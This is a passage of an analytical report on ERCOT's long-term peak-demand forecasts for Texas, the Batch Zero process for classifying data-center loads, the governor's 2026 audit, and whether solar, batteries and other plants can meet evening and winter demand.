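| Year | Economic base (GW) | New large and medium loads (GW) | Total peak (GW) |
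|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 98.1 | 14.3 | 112.4 |
| 2027 | 100.9 | 52.0 | 152.9 |
| 2028 | 102.4 | 119.0 | 221.4 |
| 2029 | 105.4 | 172.6 | 278.0 |
| 2030 | 107.3 | 212.4 | 319.7 |
| 2031 | 108.0 | 238.7 | 346.7 |
| 2032 | 111.3 | 256.5 | 367.8 |

Data centers other than crypto mines made up 228 GW of the 243 GW of large loads counted for 2032. Factories, refineries and oil fields together made up less than 6 GW. The remaining 13.5 GW or so in the table's last row is presumably medium loads, which are sites asking for between 25 and 75 MW.

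The forecast's early years are the easiest to check. It shows peak demand rising by 40 GW between 2026 and 2027, more than it had risen since 2000. The forecast for 2026 was 112.4 GW, but the record peak set in July was 21 GW lower. An error of 23% only three months after publication is a very bad sign for the later years, which depend on the same reports from utilities.

ERCOT's list of applications also suggests that the forecast included many early-stage projects. In April, ERCOT counted 445.8 GW of applications, of which 321 GW had no studies submitted. The other 125 GW or so had at least some engineering work submitted, but the forecast included 243 GW of large loads. If the two lists cover the same projects, about half or more of the forecast's large loads had no studies submitted. Large sites already drawing power at the time totaled 5.9 GW.

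ERCOT's news release described the forecast as "not a prediction of what will be built". The same day, ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, told the PUC that ERCOT had concerns about using the forecast for any transmission or reliability study, Utility Dive reported. In effect, ERCOT published the forecast because the rules required it, and asked for permission to change it.

### The two corrections ERCOT offered

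On 18 May, ERCOT filed two proposals in Project 59772, the PUC's case on adjusting the forecast. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) explains that the first would have updated the realization rate. In 2025, utilities had reported which data centers and other computing sites were due to start by 1 March 2026. ERCOT would have checked how many of these had started and reduced the April forecast accordingly. The second proposal would replace the utilities' list with the large loads in Batch Zero.

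ERCOT's notice of the filing explains how it would measure the realization rate but gives no percentage. The 2025 rates show how much the forecast would depend on it. Counting only 49.8% of the 256.5 GW of new loads would lower the 2032 peak to about 239 GW. Counting only 27.6%, the combined rate for data centers in officer letters, would lower it to about 182 GW. Both results are rough illustrations, since ERCOT never meant either rate to apply to every kind of project. Still, the 57 GW gap between them is two-thirds of the growth that Vegas described in July.

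Another weakness of a realization rate, for people who plan power lines, is that it can give a fair estimate for the whole state without identifying which sites will open. If one of four data centers goes ahead, ERCOT needs a full-size line to that one and none to the other three. A forecast that counts a quarter of each site's demand could get the total right but put much of the demand in the wrong places.

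ERCOT preferred Batch Zero partly for this reason. It also argued that the study would lead to a transmission plan that utilities could act on, and that the industry had examined the Batch Zero criteria more closely than those behind the April forecast. The disadvantage was that the number would not be ready until mid-August.

The PUC's staff agreed with ERCOT, and on 18 June the commissioners told ERCOT to use the Batch Zero base load, which consists of projects mature enough to receive their full allocation without a new study. According to ERCOT's June overview, the commissioners chose it because the batch process had been through extensive public comment and would base planning on actual numbers.

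The choice makes sense for transmission, but it creates problems for a forecast of total demand that a good realization rate would avoid. Batch Zero base load depends on how far a project has advanced on paper. ERCOT counts that load at full size even though earlier data centers used about half of what they requested, which tends to make the forecast too high. Leaving out projects that were not ready in July 2026 tends to make it too low, since some of them could easily be running by 2032. There is no particular reason to expect these errors to cancel.

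### Where 175 GW came from

Vegas's slides for the Senate hearing include neither the 175 GW figure nor a calculation that produces it, so its origin has to be inferred. The simplest explanation is that ERCOT added the Batch Zero base load to its economic base. On 28 July, the day before the hearing, ERCOT counted 65 GW of projects as eligible for base-load treatment. Adding them to the 2032 economic base of 111.3 GW gives 176.3 GW, which a speaker might reasonably call about 175.

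The circumstances support this. Six weeks earlier, the PUC had told ERCOT to build the forecast in exactly this way. The 65 GW also matches the amount Webb reported that large projects would add.

The 175 GW figure could also have come from a long-term forecast that ERCOT had to send to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability across the continent, before the Batch Zero number was ready. Hanson and colleagues reported on 8 July that ERCOT had used a placeholder, adding the large loads from the 2025 adjusted forecast to the new base forecast. They did not give its total, but it can be roughly estimated from the 2025 planning version of 150 to 156 GW. If ordinary demand grew 1.2% a year from the 2024 peak, it would account for about 93 GW of that in 2031, leaving 57 to 63 GW of large loads. Adding those loads to the 2026 base forecast for 2032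 gives about 169 to 175 GW.

Both calculations give about the right number, so either could be the one Vegas used. Webb's 65 GW figure makes the Batch Zero explanation more likely.

If it is correct, it also explains why the 175 GW figure seems to leave as much as 19 GW of growth for ordinary customers. Only about 13 GW of that is growth ERCOT's model projects after 2026. The rest is the gap between the base forecast and actual demand in the summer that had just ended.

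ERCOT may already have corrected this. According to Hanson and colleagues, it set the base's 2026 value to match the midpoint of its monthly outlook. If the whole base moved down by 7 GW, the same sum would give about 170 GW in 2032. Some sites may also be counted twice. The base includes large sites already in operation, and these could also qualify for Batch Zero, according to the slides Vegas showed the senators. In April, 5.9 GW of such sites were running, so the overlap could be several gigawatts at most.

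The assumption about how much power each project uses matters much more. If all 65 GW of projects opened but peaked at 49.8% of the power they requested, as earlier data centers did, they would add 32 GW, and the 2032 peak would be about 144 GW.

In the same count, projects totaling another 25 GW could still qualify as base load once ERCOT had reviewed their studies, which would raise the total to about 201 GW. A further 114 GW was eligible as "studied load", which receives only as much power as the Batch Zero study finds the grid can serve. Including all of that would raise the total to about 315 GW, which is close to a ceiling for Batch Zero because the study may find that the grid can serve only part of the 114 GW.

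So 175 GW is best understood as the peak Texas would reach if every project that looked mature in July 2026 opened on time and at full size, and no other large project opened. Neither condition is likely. The 175 GW figure is far more sensible for planning than 368 GW, but unlike the 50/50 base forecast, it is not a central estimate.

### The official replacement

ERCOT had planned to classify the Batch Zero projects by 7 August 2026 and finish the forecast soon afterward. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to verify data center projects before letting any advance. The same day, ERCOT (2026) announced that it would not send out the classifications on time.

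On 20 August, ERCOT (2026) told the PUC that it would classify projects conditionally by the end of the month but that final decisions had to wait for the audit. It recommended delaying the long-term forecast until then, because a forecast based on verified projects would be more accurate than the alternatives. It did not ask to change the method. ERCOT is due to file its audit reports on 10 December, and the PUC meets a week later. Under that schedule, the official replacement for the 368 GW forecast cannot appear before mid-December 2026.

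Until it does, the 65 GW count is provisional. Vegas showed the same figure to a House committee on 19 August, still using data from 28 July, and said final decisions would come "later this year". The audit can lower the count by removing projects that fail verification or don't respond, and ERCOT's review of the undecided 25 GW could raise it.

In September, Utility Dive's *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (2026) still gave ERCOT's long-term forecast as 154 GW by 2035. That figure probably comes from the 2025 forecast, since it matches a peak of 154,077 MW on a chart in Lamb and Morris's slides from April 2025. It and the 175 GW forecast for 2032 are based on different lists of projects, so the lower figure for the later year doesn't mean that ERCOT expects demand to fall in the early 2030s.

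### The cost of guessing too high or too low

ERCOT uses the long-term forecast to plan transmission, to judge whether there will be enough power plants, and to decide how many plants can shut down for maintenance at once, so an error in the forecast affects all of these decisions.

Overestimating demand is expensive mainly because of transmission. ERCOT endorsed $3.8 billion of transmission projects in 2024 and $14.0 billion in 2025, according to *System Planning and Weatherization Update* (Hobbs, 2026). By the end of April 2026, it was reviewing another $28.9 billion. Customers pay for a line over decades, even if the data center it was built to serve never opens. Batch Zero offers some protection. Vegas told the board in June that ERCOT would study the lines again after developers had committed and remove upgrades that were no longer necessary.

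The effect on power plants is less direct, because ERCOT cannot order anyone to build them. Planners look for enough dependable capacity to exceed the expected peak by a reserve margin. Hanson and colleagues reported a provisional summer target of 22%, up from 13.75%. At that margin, a peak of 175 GW requires about 214 GW of dependable capacity, while a peak of 120 GW requires about 146 GW. The difference is 68 GW, roughly three-quarters of the July record. A forecast that is too high can make a manageable situation look like a severe shortage and strengthen the case for paying gas plants in ways that customers would later regret. An inflated forecast also leaves less room for planned maintenance, which makes breakdowns more likely.

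An overestimate mostly costs money, but an underestimate causes delays and can make the grid less reliable. If the forecast is too low, transmission lines are finished late, and data centers that are ready to open have to wait or connect to a grid that is too weak for them. Investors also see less need for new power plants, and by the time the demand is obvious, it may be too late to build them before it arrives.

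Having no usable forecast also causes problems. The PUC allowed ERCOT to skip its 2026 transmission plan and its May report comparing capacity with demand. In place of the report, ERCOT posted figures for expected generating capacity over five years (*Generation Capacity Information in Lieu of May 2026 Report*, 2026). This gave investors the supply half of the comparison but not the demand half, which was what they most wanted to know.

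ERCOT's next capacity report is due in December 2026, but ERCOT warned in August that the audit might delay it. Sierra Club expects the report to look less alarming than the December 2025 one, because ERCOT will not approve all the projects assumed in that report. Hobbs told the board that the new report would include scenarios in which large customers cut their use under Senate Bill 6. The working group on supply also expected it to show what happens when some of the studied load is added to the Batch Zero forecast. Using several scenarios suits a forecast that can move by 30 GW depending on how much of their requested power data centers use.

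## How many of the planned data centers will be built

Only about 31 GW of the 445.8 GW of large loads in ERCOT's queue in April 2026 had met the main requirements. Of that, 5.9 GW was drawing power, 3.2 GW had permission to start but was not yet operating, and 22 GW had cleared ERCOT's review, signed connection agreements and put up money for the work. ERCOT was still reviewing 93.7 GW, and the other 72% of the queue had no studies submitted.

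The queue has grown since then. The categories that ERCOT (2026) showed a House committee in August add up to about 498 GW from 688 projects, as of 28 July. But a long queue is weak evidence of future demand. A company only has to fill out an information form to join, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June.

The 315 least advanced projects, which lack a qualifying study, averaged about 870 MW, twice the average of the 150 most advanced. Speculators may be requesting more power than they need, since a larger request costs no more. But newer AI sites are also bigger than older ones, and the 127 projects in the middle of the process averaged about 900 MW, so size alone doesn't identify a speculative request.

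### Why one project can appear more than once

A developer who wants one data center may request power in several places and plan to build wherever it arrives first. Each request adds its full size to the queue, so three requests for the same 500 MW data center add 1,500 MW, although the developer will build at most 500 MW. Experts think a substantial part of the queue is speculative or duplicative, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

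The final rules for Batch Zero, in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), require developers to disclose duplicate requests under oath. A developer must tell its utility about any "substantially similar" request in Texas that, if approved, would lead the developer to withdraw or significantly change the current one. Significant changes include a delay of a year or more, a change in size of at least 20%, and a new connection point.

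The disclosure rule will show ERCOT only some of the overlap. Developers have to disclose duplicate requests but don't have to withdraw them. The rule doesn't cover requests in other states, so a company choosing between Texas and Ohio has nothing to report. Each developer also reports only its own requests. If an AI company invites three developers to bid for one data center, all three can apply for power and truthfully swear that they have no duplicate.

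### How Batch Zero sorts the projects

Utilities used to study large projects one at a time. ERCOT (2026) explained in June that each new project could invalidate the studies of those ahead of it, and that the repeated studies delayed everyone. In Batch Zero, ERCOT studies projects together and puts each in one of three classes. Base load keeps the capacity that earlier studies gave it, while studied load may receive all, part or none of the capacity requested. Excluded load must wait for a later batch, and ERCOT plans to take applications for the next one from summer 2027.

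Some projects count as base load because they are already running, had qualified for ERCOT's stability checks by 1 May 2026, or helped justify new power lines in a 2024 plan for the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas. Others are joining an existing power plant and had applied to the PUC by 4 March. A project that fits none of these descriptions can qualify by showing either that it has a customer or that it has builders:

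| Requirement | Base load with a customer | Base load with builders | Studied load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | Complete and valid | Complete and valid | At least partly done |
| Land | Deed, long lease or purchase agreement | Deed, long lease or purchase agreement | Any of these, or an option to buy or lease |
| Financial security | Share of the cost of grid upgrades, sometimes zero | Share of the cost of grid upgrades, sometimes zero | $50,000 per MW |
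| Cost of its own connection | Covered | Covered | Not yet required |
| Equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive | Ordered | Not required | Not required |
| Customer for the site | The developer itself, or a contract of at least five years | Not required | Not required |
| Local approvals | Not required | Obtained | Not required |
| Construction | Order to start building the grid connection | Binding contracts for the whole site and its substation | Not required |
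| Similar requests in Texas | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |

Meeting either set of base load requirements is much better evidence that a data center will be built than submitting an information form. But neither set requires both a customer and a builder. A developer can qualify with a construction contract and no tenant, and an empty data center uses very little power. The requirements for the studied class are much weaker. A studied project needs only an option on the land and the security payment, although the Tribune reported in June that projects in Batch Zero would already have secured financing and land.

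A project's class also depends on the dates of its studies. In March, ERCOT proposed accepting older studies automatically only if the projects had met the relevant requirements by 4 March. Crusoe, a data center developer, asked for 1 June, while Satoshi Energy and Engie asked for 10 July. The final rules keep 4 March for automatic acceptance but also admit projects that qualified by 10 July, in order of date. A later study counts only if it accounted for the projects ahead of it in the same area. Two equally serious projects can therefore fall into different classes because one utility finished its work in February and the other in June.

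In June, ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify as base or studied load. By 28 July, about 205 GW was eligible based on the projects' studies. ERCOT had not yet checked land, security and the other requirements, so the final total should be smaller. Forty-seven projects, asking for 20 GW, had at least one qualifying study but had already dropped out because they did not send ERCOT a computer model of their equipment by the deadline.

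### A 500 MW site under the rules

Suppose a developer wants to open a 500 MW data center in 2028. It has an option to buy the land and one study that ERCOT has approved, but no tenant or construction contract. By 10 July 2026 it submits its computer model. By 24 July it posts security of $50,000 per MW, or $25 million, as cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee from a parent company with a good enough credit rating. The data center then enters Batch Zero as studied load.

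ERCOT then works out how much power the grid can reliably deliver to the site in each year from 2028 to 2032. It adjusts the results with two rules. A site's allocation cannot fall from one year to the next, so ERCOT lowers the earlier year to match. And for a site this large, an allocation below 100 MW becomes zero. With invented results for the study, the site would receive:

| | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
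|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid could serve (MW) | 80 | 300 | 250 | 400 | 500 |
| Site receives (MW) | 0 | 250 | 250 | 400 | 500 |

The developer would have 30 days to sign a connection agreement on those terms. If it refused, it would leave Batch Zero and need a place in a later batch. If it signed, it would keep its allocation even after ERCOT repeated the study without the projects that had dropped out.

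The $25 million security payment should discourage small speculators much more than large companies holding several sites in reserve. It is a lot of money for a landowner hoping to sell a site with access to power, but very little for a company planning to spend billions of dollars on a data center. A guarantee from a parent company may not tie up any cash.

Now suppose the same developer owns the land, has valid studies, and has signed a tenant for at least five years after the site reaches full size. It has also ordered the equipment with long delivery times and told the utility to start building the connection. The site becomes base load and doesn't compete for an allocation. The developer may also owe less security than before, since the amount is zero if its studies found that the site needed no grid upgrades.

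Some of the 65 GW of projects eligible as base load might not be at full power by 2032, though the 175 GW figure seems to include all of them at full size. If a site needs a new power line to reach full size, ERCOT counts the extra demand only from the year the line should open. When a line isn't on ERCOT's list of planned projects, ERCOT can assume that it opens in 2034.

### The governor's directive of 3 August

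Four days before ERCOT was due to classify the projects, Governor Abbott sought to keep the grid stable by ordering a "comprehensive verification and audit" of all data centers trying to connect. No project could move forward until the PUC and ERCOT had finished the audit, and they had to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*. Abbott wanted regulators to look at each project's owners, public subsidies, power and water needs, on-site generation, cooling technology and plans for dealing with its effects on nearby communities, Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reported. In his letter, he also complained that some data centers had not complied with a recent PUC survey of their water and power use, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *What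 Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*.

ERCOT responded by pausing the approvals that data centers and cryptocurrency sites of 75 MW or more need to start drawing power. Factories and other large customers can still connect, as can data centers and crypto sites between 25 and 75 MW, which deal with their local utilities. In April, 157 of these smaller projects were requesting a total of 8,766 MW.

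The pause held up 17 large projects that had finished every step except ERCOT's final approval. Their owners expect the projects' combined peak demand to reach 6,608 MW over about five years. At an even pace, they would add about 1,300 MW in the first year. A delay of four or five months could be very expensive for the owners but would hardly change the state's peak demand in 2032.

The delay to the Batch Zero study matters more for 2032. ERCOT was supposed to deliver the results by 9 April 2027. Chad Seely, its general counsel, told the PUC on 20 August that it would miss that date and did not yet have a new one. Studied projects cannot accept an allocation until the results arrive, and the rules already prevent them from opening before 2028. Utility Dive reported that Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, thought the coming session of the Legislature could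 cause further delays.

ERCOT obtained an exception that avoids some of the delay. While the audit continues, projects that ERCOT has conditionally classed as base load can go through its quarterly stability check, which tests whether the grid stays stable as new sites switch on. ERCOT expected six projects in the August round, with 1,959 MW due to start in early 2027. Up to 17 more, with 6,874 MW, could join the November round and start in spring 2027.

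The 17 projects waiting for final approval bring the total to 40 projects and about 15.4 GW that could switch on by mid-2027. That is more than twice the 5.9 GW running in April, but less than a quarter of the 65 GW. Some projects may fail the audit or open late, but this total is a far better guide to the next year than the queue. Large sites take years to reach full size, so a project that opens in 2030 may still be growing in 2032.

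### What the audit checks

The audit checks whether Batch Zero projects meet the rules and collects information about their effects on the state and local communities. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, September 2026). That is roughly the total of the 300 or so large data centers in Batch Zero and the 157 smaller projects.

ERCOT previously accepted sworn statements for many of the requirements, but it can now ask for purchase orders, delivery schedules, construction contracts and bank statements. It also plans to inspect some sites that want to start before April 2027. A developer can explain any inconsistency before ERCOT removes the project from Batch Zero.

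Even before Abbott's letter, the June rules let ERCOT demand evidence, visit sites and remove any developer who had made a false sworn statement. The governor mainly added the pause, checks of every project instead of a selection, and the questions about communities.

Many developers were not ready for ERCOT's review. By 20 August ERCOT had reviewed 290 of their computer models and initially found only about 18% acceptable. Formatting may partly explain the low rate, since ERCOT said developers had submitted their data in very different ways. They had 24 days to correct mistakes. Developers had also made 41 requests to waive a Batch Zero requirement. Of these, 21 were for projects that lacked a qualifying study, and ERCOT did not plan to pursue them. It was willing to consider 11 others, mostly about the deadline for posting security.

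On 3 September, ERCOT told utilities how it had conditionally classified each of their projects. Its notice, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), gave no statewide totals. According to the notice, some projects submitted as already running did not qualify on that basis, and ERCOT planned to ask the PUC to let them try again under a different part of the rules. Developers could dispute a decision to move their project from base to studied load, and those whose projects were excluded could go to dispute resolution.

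Some companies quickly published their results. Cipher, a data center developer, announced 3.2 GW of conditional classifications without saying how much was base load, according to The Energy Mag's *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). The Energy Mag's *Ionic Gets Provisional ERCOT Status for 466-MW Texas Expansion* reported that Ionic announced provisional base load status for a 466 MW expansion. Ionic's announcement is more informative for investors because the expansion won't have to compete for an allocation if it passes the audit, whereas any studied load in Cipher's total could receive only part of what it asked for, or nothing.

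On 1 December, nine days before the audit reports were due, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* web page had forms and lists of questions but no results yet. The reports should show how many projects had the land, money and contracts they claimed. But passing the audit does not commit anyone to build, and a tenant that wants a data center in 2026 may want a smaller one by 2030.

### What outside forecasters expect

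Most outside forecasts are well below 175 GW. The growth rates in this table start from the July 2026 record of 91.3 GW. The Vistra figures apply the growth rate that the company's chief executive gave to that same record.

| Source | Peak demand | Growth per year | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, April 2026 | 368 GW in 2032 | 26% | Runs the grid and doubted this figure itself |
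| Vegas, July 2026 | 175 GW in 2032 | 11.5% | Heads ERCOT, which the public would blame for a blackout |
| Ascend Analytics | 120 GW in 2030 | 7% | Sells forecasts and analysis to the power industry |
| Vistra | 111 to 115 GW in 2030 | "At least" 5% to 6% | Owns power plants and sells electricity |
| Cyrus Reed, Sierra Club | 110 to 120 GW in 2032, as an illustration | 3% to 5% | Campaigns for renewables and a pause on data centers |

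Krishnamoorti's suggestion that demand could quadruple is the main exception.

Ascend, Vistra and Reed all expect much slower growth than Vegas described, even though their interests differ. None of them is neutral. Some of Ascend's customers profit when power is scarce, but they also lose money if they invest based on a bad forecast. Vistra would gain from a boom, but it would also gain if competitors expected slow growth and built fewer plants. Reed wants a pause, and his figures support one.

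Even so, more than half of the 65 GW of base load projects could be open by 2030 under Ascend's forecast. ERCOT's model puts demand from the existing economy at about 107 GW in 2030, or 100 GW after subtracting the 7 GW by which it overestimated demand in 2026. A peak of 120 GW would then leave about 20 GW for new large customers. If they used half of the power they requested, as earlier data centers did, that would be enough for about 40 GW of projects.

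The estimate of 144 GW for 2032 assumes that all 65 GW of projects open but use about half of the power they requested. The same correction lowers it to about 137 GW, which is much closer to the outside forecasts than to 175 GW. In 2025, ERCOT applied a rate of 55.4% to projects without signed agreements. If only that share of the projects opened, the peak would be about 122 GW. Extending Vistra's and Ascend's growth rates to 2032 gives 122 to 138 GW.

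The close match is partly luck, and both rates could be wrong for AI data centers. The 55.4% rate probably discounts projects with contracts and land too heavily. The calculation also leaves out the 114 GW of projects eligible as studied load, some of which could open from 2028. Allowing for both, data centers and other large projects seem more likely to add 20 to 35 GW to peak demand by 2032 than the full 65 GW. Reaching 65 GW would require nearly every mature project to open on time and use almost all the power it requested, or much of the studied load to arrive early.

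### Could a shortage of power plants limit growth?

Ascend's forecast is low partly because it expects a shortage of power plants to keep some data centers from opening. That would happen only if somebody stopped them. Batch Zero allocates room on the transmission grid based on whether power lines can carry electricity to each site, and it does not require developers to prove that the state will have enough power plants. A data center with an allocation, a finished connection and a successful audit could switch on in a year when the state was short of power.

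A shortage could still slow growth indirectly. Tenants and lenders may avoid Texas if they expect very high prices or frequent orders to cut power use. The PUC or the Legislature could make new connections depend on new supply, and the August directive shows how quickly the state can stop approvals. But these limits work only if people act before the shortage arrives. A data center that opens in 2027, when power is cheap, will probably still be running in 2030. Ascend may well be right that supply will grow too slowly, but this is less reassuring for other customers than its forecast suggests.

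Shortages of electrical equipment limit construction more directly, because a site cannot open without a transformer. Some base load projects have already ordered all the equipment that takes 18 months or longer to arrive. Studied projects don't have to do this, so shortages are more likely to delay them.

The main argument against Ascend's view is that data centers may bring their own power, and Batch Zero can give those that do a larger allocation. To qualify, a new generator had to be in ERCOT's process by 10 July 2026, and the project drops out if the developer later makes the generator smaller or changes its technology. A developer that finds in 2028 that the grid is short of power therefore cannot add a generator to keep its place in Batch Zero, though it might join a later batch.

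Some data centers may not connect to the grid. Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Their power use would not count toward ERCOT's peak demand, so developers could build many more data centers in Texas than the growth in that figure suggests.

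## Whether solar and batteries can supply power after dark and in winter

On 22 July 2026, ERCOT met the highest demand in its history with more than 20 GW to spare and did not ask Texans to save power. Solar panels at times produced more than 45% of the state's electricity, and batteries delivered a record 11,980 MW, according to The Texas Tribune. That day is the best evidence for Reed's side, but it is much stronger evidence about hot afternoons than about nights and winter storms, when data centers also use power.

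### How Texas met the July record

IEEFA's *By the Numbers* (Wamsted and Feaster 2026) reports that solar output reached 33,634 MW that day and was still 28,712 MW in the hour of peak demand, nearly a third of what Texas was using. Battery output rose as the sun went down. At 8 p.m. batteries supplied 11,400 MW, more than coal or nuclear plants did, and at 9 p.m. they still met almost 12% of demand. Gas plants supplied about 55% of the power when net load peaked, according to Grid Status.

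Grid Status compared the day with 20 August 2024, when prices reached the cap. Peak solar output was 12.7 GW higher in July 2026, and battery output at the evening peak was 8 GW higher. Demand had grown by about 6 GW, so the new solar farms and batteries more than covered the increase in the afternoon and early evening.

Batteries beat their July record seven times by late October, reaching 13,255 MW on 23 August, during a hot spell when forecasters had expected weak wind. According to Wamsted and Feaster, the day-ahead price rose above $125 per megawatt-hour on five days from June through September, compared with 75 days in 2023. Even Walt Baum, who speaks for gas plant owners, said that Texas "blew past" the old record and "the general public never heard anything about it", as Jankowski (2026) reported in *Texas power grid has improved via solar*.

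Supply was tighter in the late evening. The highest price on 22 July came at around 10 p.m., as the batteries ran down. Prices alone also did not bring every plant online when ERCOT wanted it that month. In its overview for July, ERCOT (2026) reported ordering 22 generating units to run for a combined 422 hours, mostly to ensure it had enough capacity. That was slightly less than in June.

### Why the tightest hour is now in the evening

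Before Texas had much solar power, supply was usually tightest in the late afternoon, when air conditioners used the most power. Solar panels now cover much of that demand, but their output falls from nearly 30 GW to nothing in about three hours, while houses are still hot. Supply is therefore tightest around sunset or soon after. ERCOT's outlook for July 2026 put the greatest risk between 8 and 9 p.m. (ERCOT, 2026).

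Data centers make it harder to supply power at night than air conditioning does, because their demand doesn't fall as the air cools. In July, demand on the grid ranged from 51.4 GW to the record of 91 GW. Adding a constant 65 GW would have raised the month's highest demand by 71% and its lowest by 126%. Solar farms could supply some of the extra power in the afternoon, but at 3 a.m. all of it would have to come from wind, batteries or fuel.

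ERCOT's December 2025 forecast also shows demand growing faster in the evening than in the late afternoon. Between 2026 and 2030, demand on the peak summer day is projected to grow by 44.8 GW (55%) at 9 p.m. and by 43.9 GW (47%) at 5 p.m., according to Warnken and Olson (2026) in *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments*.

In June 2026, demand was higher than a year earlier at all hours of the day, though the month was not especially hot, according to Energy GPS's *ERCOT Battery-Adjusted Net Load* (2026). Overnight, demand grew faster than wind output, so net load rose. But batteries supplied enough power at peak times that the most other plants had to supply in any hour in early July was about the same as in earlier years. So far, batteries have kept up with demand growth in the evening but have done much less to meet it after midnight.

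### How much energy one night would take

News stories usually give a battery's power in megawatts, but for a long night its energy in megawatt-hours matters more.

If the 65 GW of data centers and other projects that Vegas described all ran at full power through ten hours of darkness, they would use 650 gigawatt-hours (GWh). July's record battery output of about 12 GW, held for two hours, would supply 24 GWh, less than 4% of that. Texas had 21,564 MW of batteries in July. If they can run at full power for one to two hours, the whole fleet stores between 22 and 43 GWh when fully charged.

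| Need or source | Energy over ten dark hours (GWh) |
|---|---|
| 65 GW of constant demand | 650 |
| Batteries at July's record rate for two hours | 24 |
| All the batteries operating in July 2026, emptied once | 22 to 43 |
| New batteries with signed agreements, due by 2030, emptied once | About 51 |
| Every battery now applying to connect, emptied once | 398 |
| Each extra 10 GW of wind or gas power, running all night | 100 |

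The 51 GWh figure combines data from two sources. Sierra Club lists 21.2 GW of new batteries with signed connection agreements and opening dates by 2030. ERCOT's overview puts the average duration of such projects at about 2.4 hours, longer than that of most batteries today. The 398 GWh would cover more than half of the 650 GWh, but developers will not build every battery in the queue.

Batteries also have to charge. The same 65 GW of data centers would use 910 GWh in the other 14 hours of the day, bringing the daily total to 1,560 GWh. All the power plants in ERCOT together averaged about 1,660 GWh a day in July. New solar farms would therefore have to supply the data centers during the day before they had any power left to store for the night.

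Existing power plants help much more than batteries, because many have spare capacity after the evening peak. Sierra Club's table lists about 90 GW of gas, coal and nuclear plants. Between 8.5 and 19.7 GW of such capacity was out of service at any time in the summer of 2025, according to Texas RE, the regional body that monitors and enforces reliability standards. That leaves 70 to 81 GW. When net load peaked on 22 July, these plants had to supply roughly 64 GW after batteries had contributed, so they may have had 6 to 17 GW to spare then and considerably more by 4 a.m.

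On a similar night with 75 GW of plants working and an assumed average net load of 65 GW over the ten hours, the plants could produce another 100 GWh. A full discharge from today's batteries would bring the total to about 120 to 145 GWh, enough for 12 to 14 GW of new data centers. This estimate is optimistic because spare gas capacity at 4 a.m. cannot meet demand at 9 p.m.

However, the full 65 GW is unlikely to arrive by 2032. If large projects add 20 to 35 GW instead, they will need 200 to 350 GWh over the same ten hours, leaving a shortfall of roughly 55 to 230 GWh. Batteries that already have signed agreements would cover nearly all of the low estimate. Covering the high estimate would take more than four times as many new batteries, or another 23 GW of plants or wind farms running all night. Growth in ordinary demand and any retirements of old coal plants would increase the shortfall.

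The answer also depends on the wind, which varies from night to night. Texas has about 41 GW of wind farms, and nights are usually windier than days. A night with 15 GW more wind power than on 22 July would bring an extra 150 GWh, more than all the batteries in the state combined can hold. But the wind was very weak on 22 July, and planners have to prepare for nights like that one. More wind farms would cut Texas's yearly gas use far more than they would cut the number of gas plants it needs on a still night.

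Solar and batteries could meet a good deal of growth in evening demand, particularly if new batteries can discharge for longer. But the solar and batteries now planned could not supply most of the power that 65 GW of data centers would need through a summer night with little wind.

### Winter mornings and long storms

Joshua Rhodes, a power grid expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Jankowski that the new resources are useful when it is hot outside. In late December, nights last nearly 14 hours, and heating demand often peaks just before sunrise. A constant 65 GW over such a night comes to about 910 GWh.

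In its preview of last winter, ERCOT (2025) put the riskiest hours between 6 and 9 a.m. and between 6 and 9 p.m. Batteries can help with both peaks only if they recharge in between. After the evening peak, there is no solar power, so they have to recharge from wind farms or from other plants with spare capacity.

Winter demand has also grown quickly, by about 30 GW in ten years. The winter record of 80,525 MW was set on 20 February 2025. Texas RE puts the reserve margin that morning at about 9.9%, compared with spare capacity of about 22% of demand at the July 2026 peak. The grid had enough power both times, but the failure of a few large plants would have mattered much more in February.

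Winter Storm Fern, from 23 to 26 January 2026, was the most recent serious test. Ice disabled about 13.5 GW of wind capacity, according to ERCOT (2026), though the loss of power was smaller because the wind had already weakened. ERCOT avoided a statewide emergency. The loss of a large power plant in Central Texas overloaded lines between San Antonio and Houston, but ERCOT handled this without rotating outages.

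The batteries had enough charge for the peak on the morning of 26 January, partly because demand the previous evening was lower than expected and the wind picked up, so they discharged less that night. Demand at the morning peak was also only 75.6 GW. ERCOT estimates that it would have been 84.6 GW, easily a winter record, if oil fields, crypto miners and other large customers had used as much power as usual. They used about 9 GW less, and data centers accounted for only 170 MW of that reduction.

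The Cannon Online's *Forecasting the Future of the ERCOT Grid, Part 1* cites Fern to criticize the state's reliance on wind and solar, and argues that in severe weather the grid depends heavily on large customers cutting their use. Fern supports the claim about large customers. It is weaker evidence against relying on wind and solar, because the grid had adequate reserves throughout the storm with wind, solar and batteries making up a large part of its capacity.

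Fern was also much milder than Uri, and the longer a storm lasts, the less batteries can do. If Texas were short by 5 GW for 48 hours, it would lack 240 GWh, more than five times what its batteries could hold in July even on the generous estimate. They could recharge at midday if the sky cleared and other plants had power to spare, but a long storm may allow neither. Batteries would still help Texas get through the two worst hours of each day and cover the sudden loss of a power plant.

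### What the monthly outlooks show

Every month, ERCOT publishes the estimated chance that it will have to declare an energy emergency. It makes the estimate about two months ahead by simulating the month's expected peak day many times with different weather and plant breakdowns. The table shows the riskiest hour of that day for several recent months.

| Month | Riskiest hour | Chance of an energy emergency |
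|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7 to 8 a.m. | 4.9% |
| January 2025 | 7 to 8 a.m. | 8.51% |
| December 2025 | 7 to 8 a.m. | Under 1% |
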